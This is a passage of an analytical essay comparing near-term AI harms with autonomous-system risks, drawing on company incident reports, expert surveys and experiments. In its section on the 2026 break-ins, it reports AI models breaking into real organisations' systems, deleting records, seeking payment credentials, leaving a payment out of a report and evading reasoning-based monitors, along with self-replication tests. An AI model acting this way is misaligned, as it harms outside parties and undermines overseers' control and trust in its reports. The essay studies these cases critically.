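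In an episode that spread even further, the operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events celebrating Ukraine with material on Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event, a Polish outlet wrote about it, and a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI thought this might be the widest-reaching operation it had seen.

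Very little of that reach came from machine-written text. Most of it came from teachers, reporters and a politician spreading the material. AI-made fakes were a minority of the Russians' work. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in these they sometimes took credit for things they had not done. The reports are therefore poor evidence of success unless an independent source confirms them, as the Peruvian outlet did for the school event.

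The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles, and placed nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Across the campaigns, OpenAI found that false stories in established outlets reached more people than fake accounts did.

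AI probably helped the Iranians more than it helped the Russians. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that it let the Iranians produce prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. OpenAI, however, thought the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier.

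Nobody knows how many minds either campaign changed. A denial shows only that an official noticed a claim, and a count of two million followers doesn't show how many people were reading. Other cases from 2026 look weaker. In August, OpenAI described a Russian campaign that apparently reached small audiences, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no apparent shift in public opinion from accounts that probably originated in China. But OpenAI can investigate only the operators it catches using its models. The same limit applies to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of case studies on scams, influence operations and other misuse of its Claude models. A propagandist who runs a downloaded model on his own computer will not appear in either company's reports.

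### Experiments on persuasion

Unlike the campaign reports, controlled experiments can measure how far AI changes the mind of a person who pays attention to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which strategy to use by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the most persuasive versions also got more of their facts wrong.

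*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports similar tests run before real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted opposition voters by around ten points.

These experiments measure cause and effect better than any of the fraud figures do, because the researchers compared people who had the persuasive conversation with similar people who did not. The models they used are now old, so today's effects could be larger. But the experiments don't measure how many people such persuasion would reach outside a study. The participants had agreed to spend several minutes with a chatbot, whereas hardly anybody looked at the Iranian comments.

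A campaign's total effect is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by how far it moves each of them. The experiments found a worrying effect on each person, but most of the campaigns reached few people. That reach could grow if the persuasion happened inside chatbots that people already consult every day.

### The break-ins of 2026

Much of the evidence on autonomous systems comes from incidents in which models entered real organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September 2026. In August, CNN reported one involving a Meta model, and in September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took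 a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic's four incidents are the best documented. All happened in security exercises, where a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. As is usual in such exercises, they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

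The damage was real but limited. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts and withdrew when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

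Anthropic's first account of these events, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic regretted having accepted those statements at face value. Its researchers had rerun the models from different points in the records and changed the evidence the models saw. When the changes made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model, shown the same computer output without the task history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

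Anthropic called the first problem biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It called the second recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. It found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the exercise, and no attempt to hide what they had done.

The finding about concealment is reassuring, but it covers only these four cases. OpenAI's wallet model left its payment out of its report, and even Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents with wide access to records and staff. Its conclusions will deserve more weight than a company's assessment of its own model.

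### How often it happens

Anthropic's figures give very different rates depending on which records or tests are counted. In July it searched about 141,000 records of exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of every kind and found four, or about one in 120 million. Its researchers also built a simulated exercise with a similar fault and no legitimate solution. In this exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

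All three rates could be accurate. The behaviour is very rare across everything the models do, and common when a task has no permitted solution but an unguarded forbidden one. The low figures are more relevant to a company deciding whether its chatbot is safe for customers. A regulator worried about long, unsupervised tasks should pay more attention to the high ones, because some of those tasks will turn out to be impossible. The simulation also has a weakness, since the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

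The count also misses anything that nobody has looked for. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. Pre-release testing had not led Anthropic to expect such bad behavior from any of its models, because no test had combined a mix of real and simulated signals with a task that had no proper solution.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's responses are another kind of evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused training for two weeks and introduced new monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company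 stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

A company that pauses development loses time that its competitors can use, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed during development. Companies seldom give up that much for a danger they think is imaginary. Critics such as Gebru could answer that a well-publicised pause also advertises how powerful a product is. Either way, the pauses are evidence of what OpenAI fears its models might do, but they provide very little evidence of harm to anyone outside the company.

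The monitoring may also work less well than the timetable implies. It relies partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, which does not always accurately reflect why the model acts. When Anthropic tried its own reasoning-based monitors on the Mythos 5 record, they missed the incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. A different set of tools, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught it reliably.

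### Money, computing power and copies

In the feared version of autonomous-system risk, a model would have to not only break into a system but also obtain resources, copy itself and keep the copies running while people tried to stop it. Models did seek resources in some of the incidents. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an account, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. It failed, and then found a way to register without paying. The wallet model took tokens for much the same reason.

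Both cases fit Bostrom's thesis about resources, but neither is evidence that a model would keep accumulating them. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was pursuing any goal beyond finishing its exercise, as Thorstad would have predicted. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency when its tasks did not require it, is harder for him to explain.

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that directly test the abilities a model would need to spread copies of itself without permission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. All five models did poorly at passing identity checks and keeping copies running, and the institute concluded that none posed a credible threat of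 self-replication.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, reported a success rate of about 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, up from 5 per cent in 2023. All these results predate the models of 2026, so the low scores offer little reassurance.

Pan and colleagues (2024) had reached a more dramatic conclusion in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. They asked two openly available models to copy themselves. One produced a working copy in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. But each trial started on a computer where the model's files were already available. An escaping model would first have to get its files out of a guarded data centre and find somewhere to run them, and the experiment did not test either step.

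Tests of this kind measure whether a model can do something when a researcher asks it to. The incidents are evidence about what models will do unasked, though only in a few odd situations. Estimating the likelihood of an escape requires both, as well as a measure of how good the defences are, which companies understandably do not publish in detail.

### What each side infers

People who put near-term harms first can point out that the FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints in a single year, while the break-ins affected a small number of organisations. The total is uncertain, but even if three-quarters of the AI-linked fraud losses had nothing to do with AI, more than $200 million would remain. The break-ins also happened in tests with safeguards off, and Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four of its incidents. A sceptic can reasonably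 conclude that the remedy is better network engineering.

People who put autonomous-system risks first think the damage so far is the wrong measure. They predicted that systems would cross limits that got in the way of a task, not that weak systems would do great harm, and models from four leading developers have now crossed such limits within a year. On this view, the damage was small because the models had modest goals and limited capabilities, and companies are working hard to increase those capabilities. Isolation helps, but Anthropic itself regards secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary defences.

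Both readings are fair as far as they go. How much the incidents should raise anyone's estimate of a *catastrophe* depends on how surprising they would be if no catastrophe were coming. Take a person who put the chance at 1 in 100. Suppose she would have expected incidents like these with a probability of 0.9 if AI were heading for catastrophe, and 0.6 if it were not. (The numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is:

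(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.015

Her estimate has risen from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If she had given such incidents a probability of only 0.1 in a safe world, it would have risen to about 8 per cent. The first calculation seems closer to the truth, because the incidents have a fairly ordinary explanation. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and the models learned to complete them too single-mindedly. The incidents should raise the estimated chance of further break-ins by much more, because they show that a commercial model can attack a stranger's computer without being told to, which someone could still have doubted in 2025.

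The new evidence is good reason to regulate how companies isolate, monitor and report on their agents, but it adds only a little to the case for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The fraud and image figures justify action against both harms now, but they are too rough to show whether a law has worked. To improve them, the FBI could ask complainants how AI was involved, and NCMEC could replace the single box on its reporting form with several, as Pfefferkorn urged. NCMEC told her that it had begun work on more detailed reporting, but that the quality of the reports would still depend on what companies chose to include.

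### Whether "long-term" still fits

Autonomous-system risks are no longer all long-term. Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, and 15 systems installed the package that Mythos 5 published. These count as near-term harms too, even though no human attacker intended them, because a company has the same trouble restoring its data whether a criminal or a badly supervised test erased it.

"Long-term" could still describe a permanent loss of control, which has not happened. But using the term there makes a forecast about timing that Hinton and many of the others most worried about this risk reject. Someone who thinks they are wrong should say so and give reasons, rather than assume it by calling the risk "long-term".

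## How experts rank the risks

Complaint figures and incident reports describe harm that has already happened, so policymakers have to rely on judgement to compare it with harm that may still come. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, collected such judgements from 272 AI risk specialists in 37 countries.

The study used the Delphi method, which gathers expert opinion through repeated anonymous questionnaires. In September 2025 the participants rated the risks and could explain their answers. In October they saw how the whole panel had answered, read the others' reasons with the names removed, and could revise their ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Anonymity discourages people from deferring to a famous colleague. Sharing reasons clears up disagreements that come only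 from reading a definition differently, but the method does not make anyone a better forecaster.

The questionnaire covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

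In a business-as-usual scenario, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (companies or states racing each other). Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

### Similar averages, different tails

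On average, the experts rated dangerous capabilities and false information about equally serious, but they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and false information a 12.8 per cent chance. A legislator who saw only the averages would miss this difference. The table shows how both results can be true. Its averages and catastrophe figures come from the panel, and the rest are invented to fit them.

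| Risk | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 6% | 14% | 26.5% | 32% | 21.5% | 3.49 |
| False information | 4.4% | 10.8% | 34% | 38% | 12.8% | 3.44 |

False information has fewer points than dangerous capabilities at the top of the scale but more in the middle, so their averages differ by only about 1 per cent. These averages treat the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor, although it is far larger in money. A severe loss on the study's scale is at most $10 billion, while a catastrophic one starts at $100 billion and can exceed $10 trillion. If a typical severe loss were $1 billion and a typical catastrophic loss $1 trillion, the expected loss from dangerous capabilities would be about $215 billion, roughly two-thirds more than the $128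 billion from false information.

The gap between the two chances of catastrophe is uncertain. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly, running from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 8.9 to 18.1 per cent for false information.

### Misalignment, disinformation and fraud

The two categories also fit the policy dispute poorly. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself), including when a criminal uses them. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems produce inadvertently. Deliberate deception by people falls under two other headings, disinformation and fraud, and the fraud heading also includes humiliating or sexual images. The closest match to autonomous-system risks is misalignment, defined in the questionnaire as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict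 with human goals or values.

Experts gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Disinformation and fraud were not among the five most severe risks. The next table compares all five categories, including these two, under pragmatic mitigations. Its figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. The study's general findings imply a range of 5 to 10 per cent for both disinformation and fraud, because every risk stayed above 5 per cent and only five others stayed above 10.

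| Category | Source of the harm | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | People or AI systems | 12% |
| Misalignment | AI systems | 9% |
| False information | AI systems, by mistake | 7% |
| Disinformation | People | 5–10% |
| Fraud | People | 5–10% |

Once governments make a reasonable effort, then, the experts see much less difference between misalignment and deliberate deception than the headline figures imply.

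They also expected that effort to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 44 per cent and from false information by about 45 per cent. The hypothetical agent law in the earlier calculation removed only 1 per cent of the risk. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so each expert imagined a different set of policies, and nobody asked the experts which policies would work or what they would cost. Legislators can take the answers as a reason to act, but can't use them to choose a bill.

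The panel's ratings indicate whom a bill should bind. For nearly every risk, the panel gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. One expert compared this to social media, where individuals are to blame for sharing falsehoods but the platforms are the best place to intervene. This favours the rules for developers, such as audits, that might be supported both by people focused on near-term harms and by those focused on autonomous systems. Among industries, the panel considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

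### What counted as a catastrophe

The 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is the chance of a catastrophe, not specifically of extinction. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global loss of privacy. When several types of harm were possible, the experts had to use the severity level of the worst one, according to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study. Two experts who both answered 20 per cent might therefore have had very different events in mind, such as an engineered pandemic and a computer virus that cost more than $100 billion.

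The 21.5 per cent figure should not replace 1 in 100 in the earlier calculation, because that calculation assumed eight billion deaths. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at 800 million deaths, participants put the chance of one by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent.

Some harms can also reach the $100 billion threshold much more easily than others. At the rate the FBI recorded in 2025, AI-linked fraud in the United States would cost less than $5 billion over five years. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some other risks already did more damage than that every year.

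It is also hard to tell how much of the harm is due to AI. When Slattery (2026), one of the study's leaders, announced the results in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every cause of these harms, not just AI. If they wouldn't, AI might merely play a part in dangers that would exist without it. The FBI's fraud figures likewise don't show how much of the fraud would have happened without AI.

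The numbers also look odd together. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 per cent

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they asked about each risk separately and catastrophes are probably correlated. A single cyberattack could count under several headings. The figures are probably more useful for ranking risks than as literal probabilities.

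### Who was on the panel

The researchers recruited the panel through their own database and contacts, nominations from colleagues, and a public form where people could put themselves forward, so it was not a random sample of AI experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part. About 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and 68 per cent were men. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

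Each expert rated severity only for risks within their self-defined expertise. There were 120 raters for dangerous capabilities and 71 for false information. Restricting the ratings this way is sensible, because a specialist in election interference may know little about self-replicating software. But people seldom spend years studying a danger they think is imaginary, so the raters for each risk were fairly inclined to take it seriously, and this bias may have been stronger for some risks than for others.

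One question avoided this problem by letting everyone choose up to three main concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, and the concentration of power second, with 23.5 per cent. Disinformation got 22.1 per cent and dangerous capabilities 21.6 per cent, a difference of one or two people. The loss of a shared sense of reality, another worry about deception, also got 21.6 per cent. PPC Land reports 18 per cent for misalignment, but its figures need some care because it mistakenly ranks fraud first, with the 27 per cent that weapons and cyberattacks received.

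If the experts had each picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 per cent of them, so these preferences are real but far from a consensus. They also differ from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity. The experts may have considered things that the severity scale leaves out, or they may have named the risks they hear about most. Neither near-term harms nor autonomous-system risks had a clear lead when everyone could choose from the full list. The last round ended before the break-ins of 2026, which could have changed some answers.

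### Knowledge, field or values

The averages don't show how much panel members disagreed. They differed most over how many points to give the catastrophic level, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Some expected advanced systems to cause severe harm by pursuing the wrong goals, while others denied that AI has goals at all.

AI researchers at large are divided too. In the AI Impacts survey, which questions thousands of authors from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, roughly 40 per cent gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. That is the summary in Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which also warns that such results can go out of date within a few years. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

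Field's survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of belief. One group regards AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. Which view someone held depended partly on their job. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A legislative committee could therefore hear very different expert opinions depending on whom it invited.

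Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard of it. This is Bostrom's thesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek survival and resources. Respondents who knew the thesis were less likely to think that people overstate the risks. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

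This is weak evidence that ignorance *causes* scepticism. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of exaggeration was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could blame their worry on that. Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's minds, although a few minutes' reading doesn't give someone thorough knowledge of a subject.

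The sample was also small. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The camps may also be less separate than the clusters suggest. While 43 per cent agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

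Differences in values seem to explain less of the dispute over existential risk than disagreements about causes and forecasts do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the points where their arguments first diverged. On existential risk, 40 per cent of these points concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values.

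The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the danger overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values appeared to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where the guests disagreed over what counts as a real relationship, though there were too few such arguments to be sure.

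Podcast guests are not a representative group either, and they often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the language models fill in missing premises, which helps, but the models' guesses could be wrong. The researchers find some support in an earlier project, which also traced the dispute mainly to disagreements about causes and forecasts. The opposing experts in that project worked together for months, but their views hardly moved closer.

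Of the three explanations, field has the clearest connection with people's views, but it is hard to separate from knowledge, because people learn the concepts their work requires. Koçak and colleagues found that values played a small role, but they studied how dangerous people think a given risk is, not which risk people would address first. Two legislators could agree that AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to help the Louisiana pupils first. Better forecasts would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss compared with a definite injury to a child.

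## Whether worry about one risk reduces worry about the other

The distraction hypothesis is partly a testable claim about psychology. If people have a fixed amount of concern, warnings about extinction should make them less concerned about fraud, fake images and misinformation. If one fear about AI makes people warier of AI in general, the same warnings should make them more concerned about those harms. Researchers were testing versions of these predictions long before ChatGPT, mostly in studies of wars, recessions and climate change.

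### A fixed sum, or one worry feeding another

In the early 1990s an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. People who could name as many national problems as they liked came up with four or five at most, on average. From limits like these, Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, concluded that public attention is zero-sum, so an issue can join the public agenda only at another issue's expense. He pictured concern as people moving between issues. For a war and a budget deficit, his model amounts to:

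change in concern about the war = *b* × (war news × concern about the deficit) − *c* × (deficit news × concern about the war)

War news draws people away from worrying about the deficit, and deficit news draws people away from worrying about the war. If *b* and *c* are both above zero, the two issues compete.

Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of news and polls starting in June 1990, when Americans' leading concerns were the deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. As he expected, the deficit and the war competed for public concern. War news drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and deficit news drew concern away from the war around the federal shutdown that October. But news about either one increased worry about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters speculating about the effect on the economy.

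He counted four of his six results as competitive, but two of the four were not statistically significant. That leaves two clear cases of competition and two of one issue increasing attention to another. Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found the public agenda "essentially competitive", although some issues rose together. Part of that competition may come from Gallup's question, which asks for the country's most important problem. Someone who answers "the war" usually doesn't also answer "the deficit".

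*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* uses the term affect generalization for the opposite prediction, that worry about one danger spills over into others. Worry about AI could follow either pattern. A warning about extinction might draw the audience away from a story about deepfakes, as the war drew it away from the deficit. Or a reporter covering a runaway agent might add a paragraph about AI scams, much as reporters in 1990 added one about the economy.

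How much one subject draws attention away from another seems to depend on how closely related they are. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) tracked what people reposted on Bluesky before and after a war involving Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Nearly half of the users who had focused on Russia's war in Ukraine switched their focus to the new war. Users who had focused on Israel and Palestine were less likely to switch, and attention to that conflict tended to rise along with attention to the new one. Other subjects, both political and non-political, lost part of their share of attention.

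Near-term harms and autonomous-system risks involve the same technology and often the same company, so they might gain attention together in the same way, while other subjects lose it. This is an analogy, though, and reposts are a narrow measure of what people care about.

### Climate change during the pandemic

Psychologists have a version of the fixed-sum theory called the *finite pool of worry*. It holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so a new fear reduces an old one. Researchers have tested it mainly on concern about climate change. Studies of the 2008 recession gave it some support, since this concern fell in Britain and the United States as the economy got worse.

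The pandemic was a harder test, because almost everybody acquired a large new worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed people in Britain about climate change in April 2019 and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. More than half called climate change a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, and a third said the reverse.

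What people posted changed much more, with the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" falling from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in its first months. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China, where attention to climate change fell as COVID-19 rose but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

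Other results are mixed. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review studies that found a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. They also cite a survey experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. In their own survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine in autumn 2023, just over half said the war had completely changed their lives, and nearly half were still rather or very worried about suffering from climate-related weather within three years. We can't know how many would have said so in peacetime, but the war had plainly not used up everyone's capacity to worry.

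The distraction hypothesis about AI is mostly about attention, not worry. A voter can stop reading about deepfakes and stay just as worried about them. The climate studies therefore count against a strong psychological version of the hypothesis, in which fear of extinction makes people care less about fraud, but they don't rule out a version in which extinction risk draws news coverage and hearings away from present harms. Evensen and colleagues also suspect that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020. Worries about AI are newer and could be easier to dislodge, so the climate results may overstate how well they would last.

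### Three experiments with headlines

Swoboda and colleagues had no controlled comparison when they examined the distraction argument. Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provided one in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

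The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

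Participants then rated the risks. In Study 1, they rated *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether the harm would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3, they asked about all three. The table shows the difference in ratings between participants who read the existential headlines and those who read none.

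| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | | | +0.31 (p = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | | | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 | | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
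| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 | | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the table shows p-values that they adjusted upwards to account for this.

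As expected, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of existential risk, at least on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates of the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate risks are also positive, as affect generalization would predict, but only the Study 1 estimate is statistically significant. Participants in every condition thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

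The exception is the −0.42 result in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. This was one of the clearer results in the paper before the adjustment, but afterward its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value of 0.051 is so close to 0.049 that missing the threshold is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

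The better reason for doubt is that Study 3 did not replicate the 0.42-point fall in Study 2. Its estimate, from a larger sample, was slightly positive. The range implied by its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely for the people it sampled. But the studies differed in two ways. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while all of those in Study 3 were American. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while everyone in Study 3 rated the whole set. Either change, or chance, might explain the different results. The plain average of the two estimates is a fall of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. If existential headlines do make present harms seem less important, the effect is probably small.

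The paper's title thus slightly overstates its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

### What five headlines cannot show

Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which suggests that the impact scale was not very sensitive. They probably answered from a general sense that each would be bad, rather than judging a catastrophe for humanity to be no worse than biased software or lost jobs. A scale that can't separate those outcomes may also miss a modest change in priorities.

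Separate scales also let participants give both risks a ten, whereas a legislator with one free month cannot devote all of it to both. The earlier studies also included rankings and a petition, which come closer to a forced choice, but the published analysis concentrates on the separate ratings.

The treatment was also weak, because reading five headlines in a paid survey is little exposure compared with months of coverage. Kestin and Soares (2026) tested a stronger treatment in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and objections for most of an hour. Among 89 people who filled in a survey before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

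The median could move only in large jumps because the survey offered only seven ranges to choose from. The average rose by about six points, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. People new to the subject moved most. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Kestin and Soares also did not ask about fraud or misinformation, so they can't tell whether the talk made those seem smaller. An experiment that combined a talk like theirs with Hoes and Gilardi's questions and control group would be more informative than either study.

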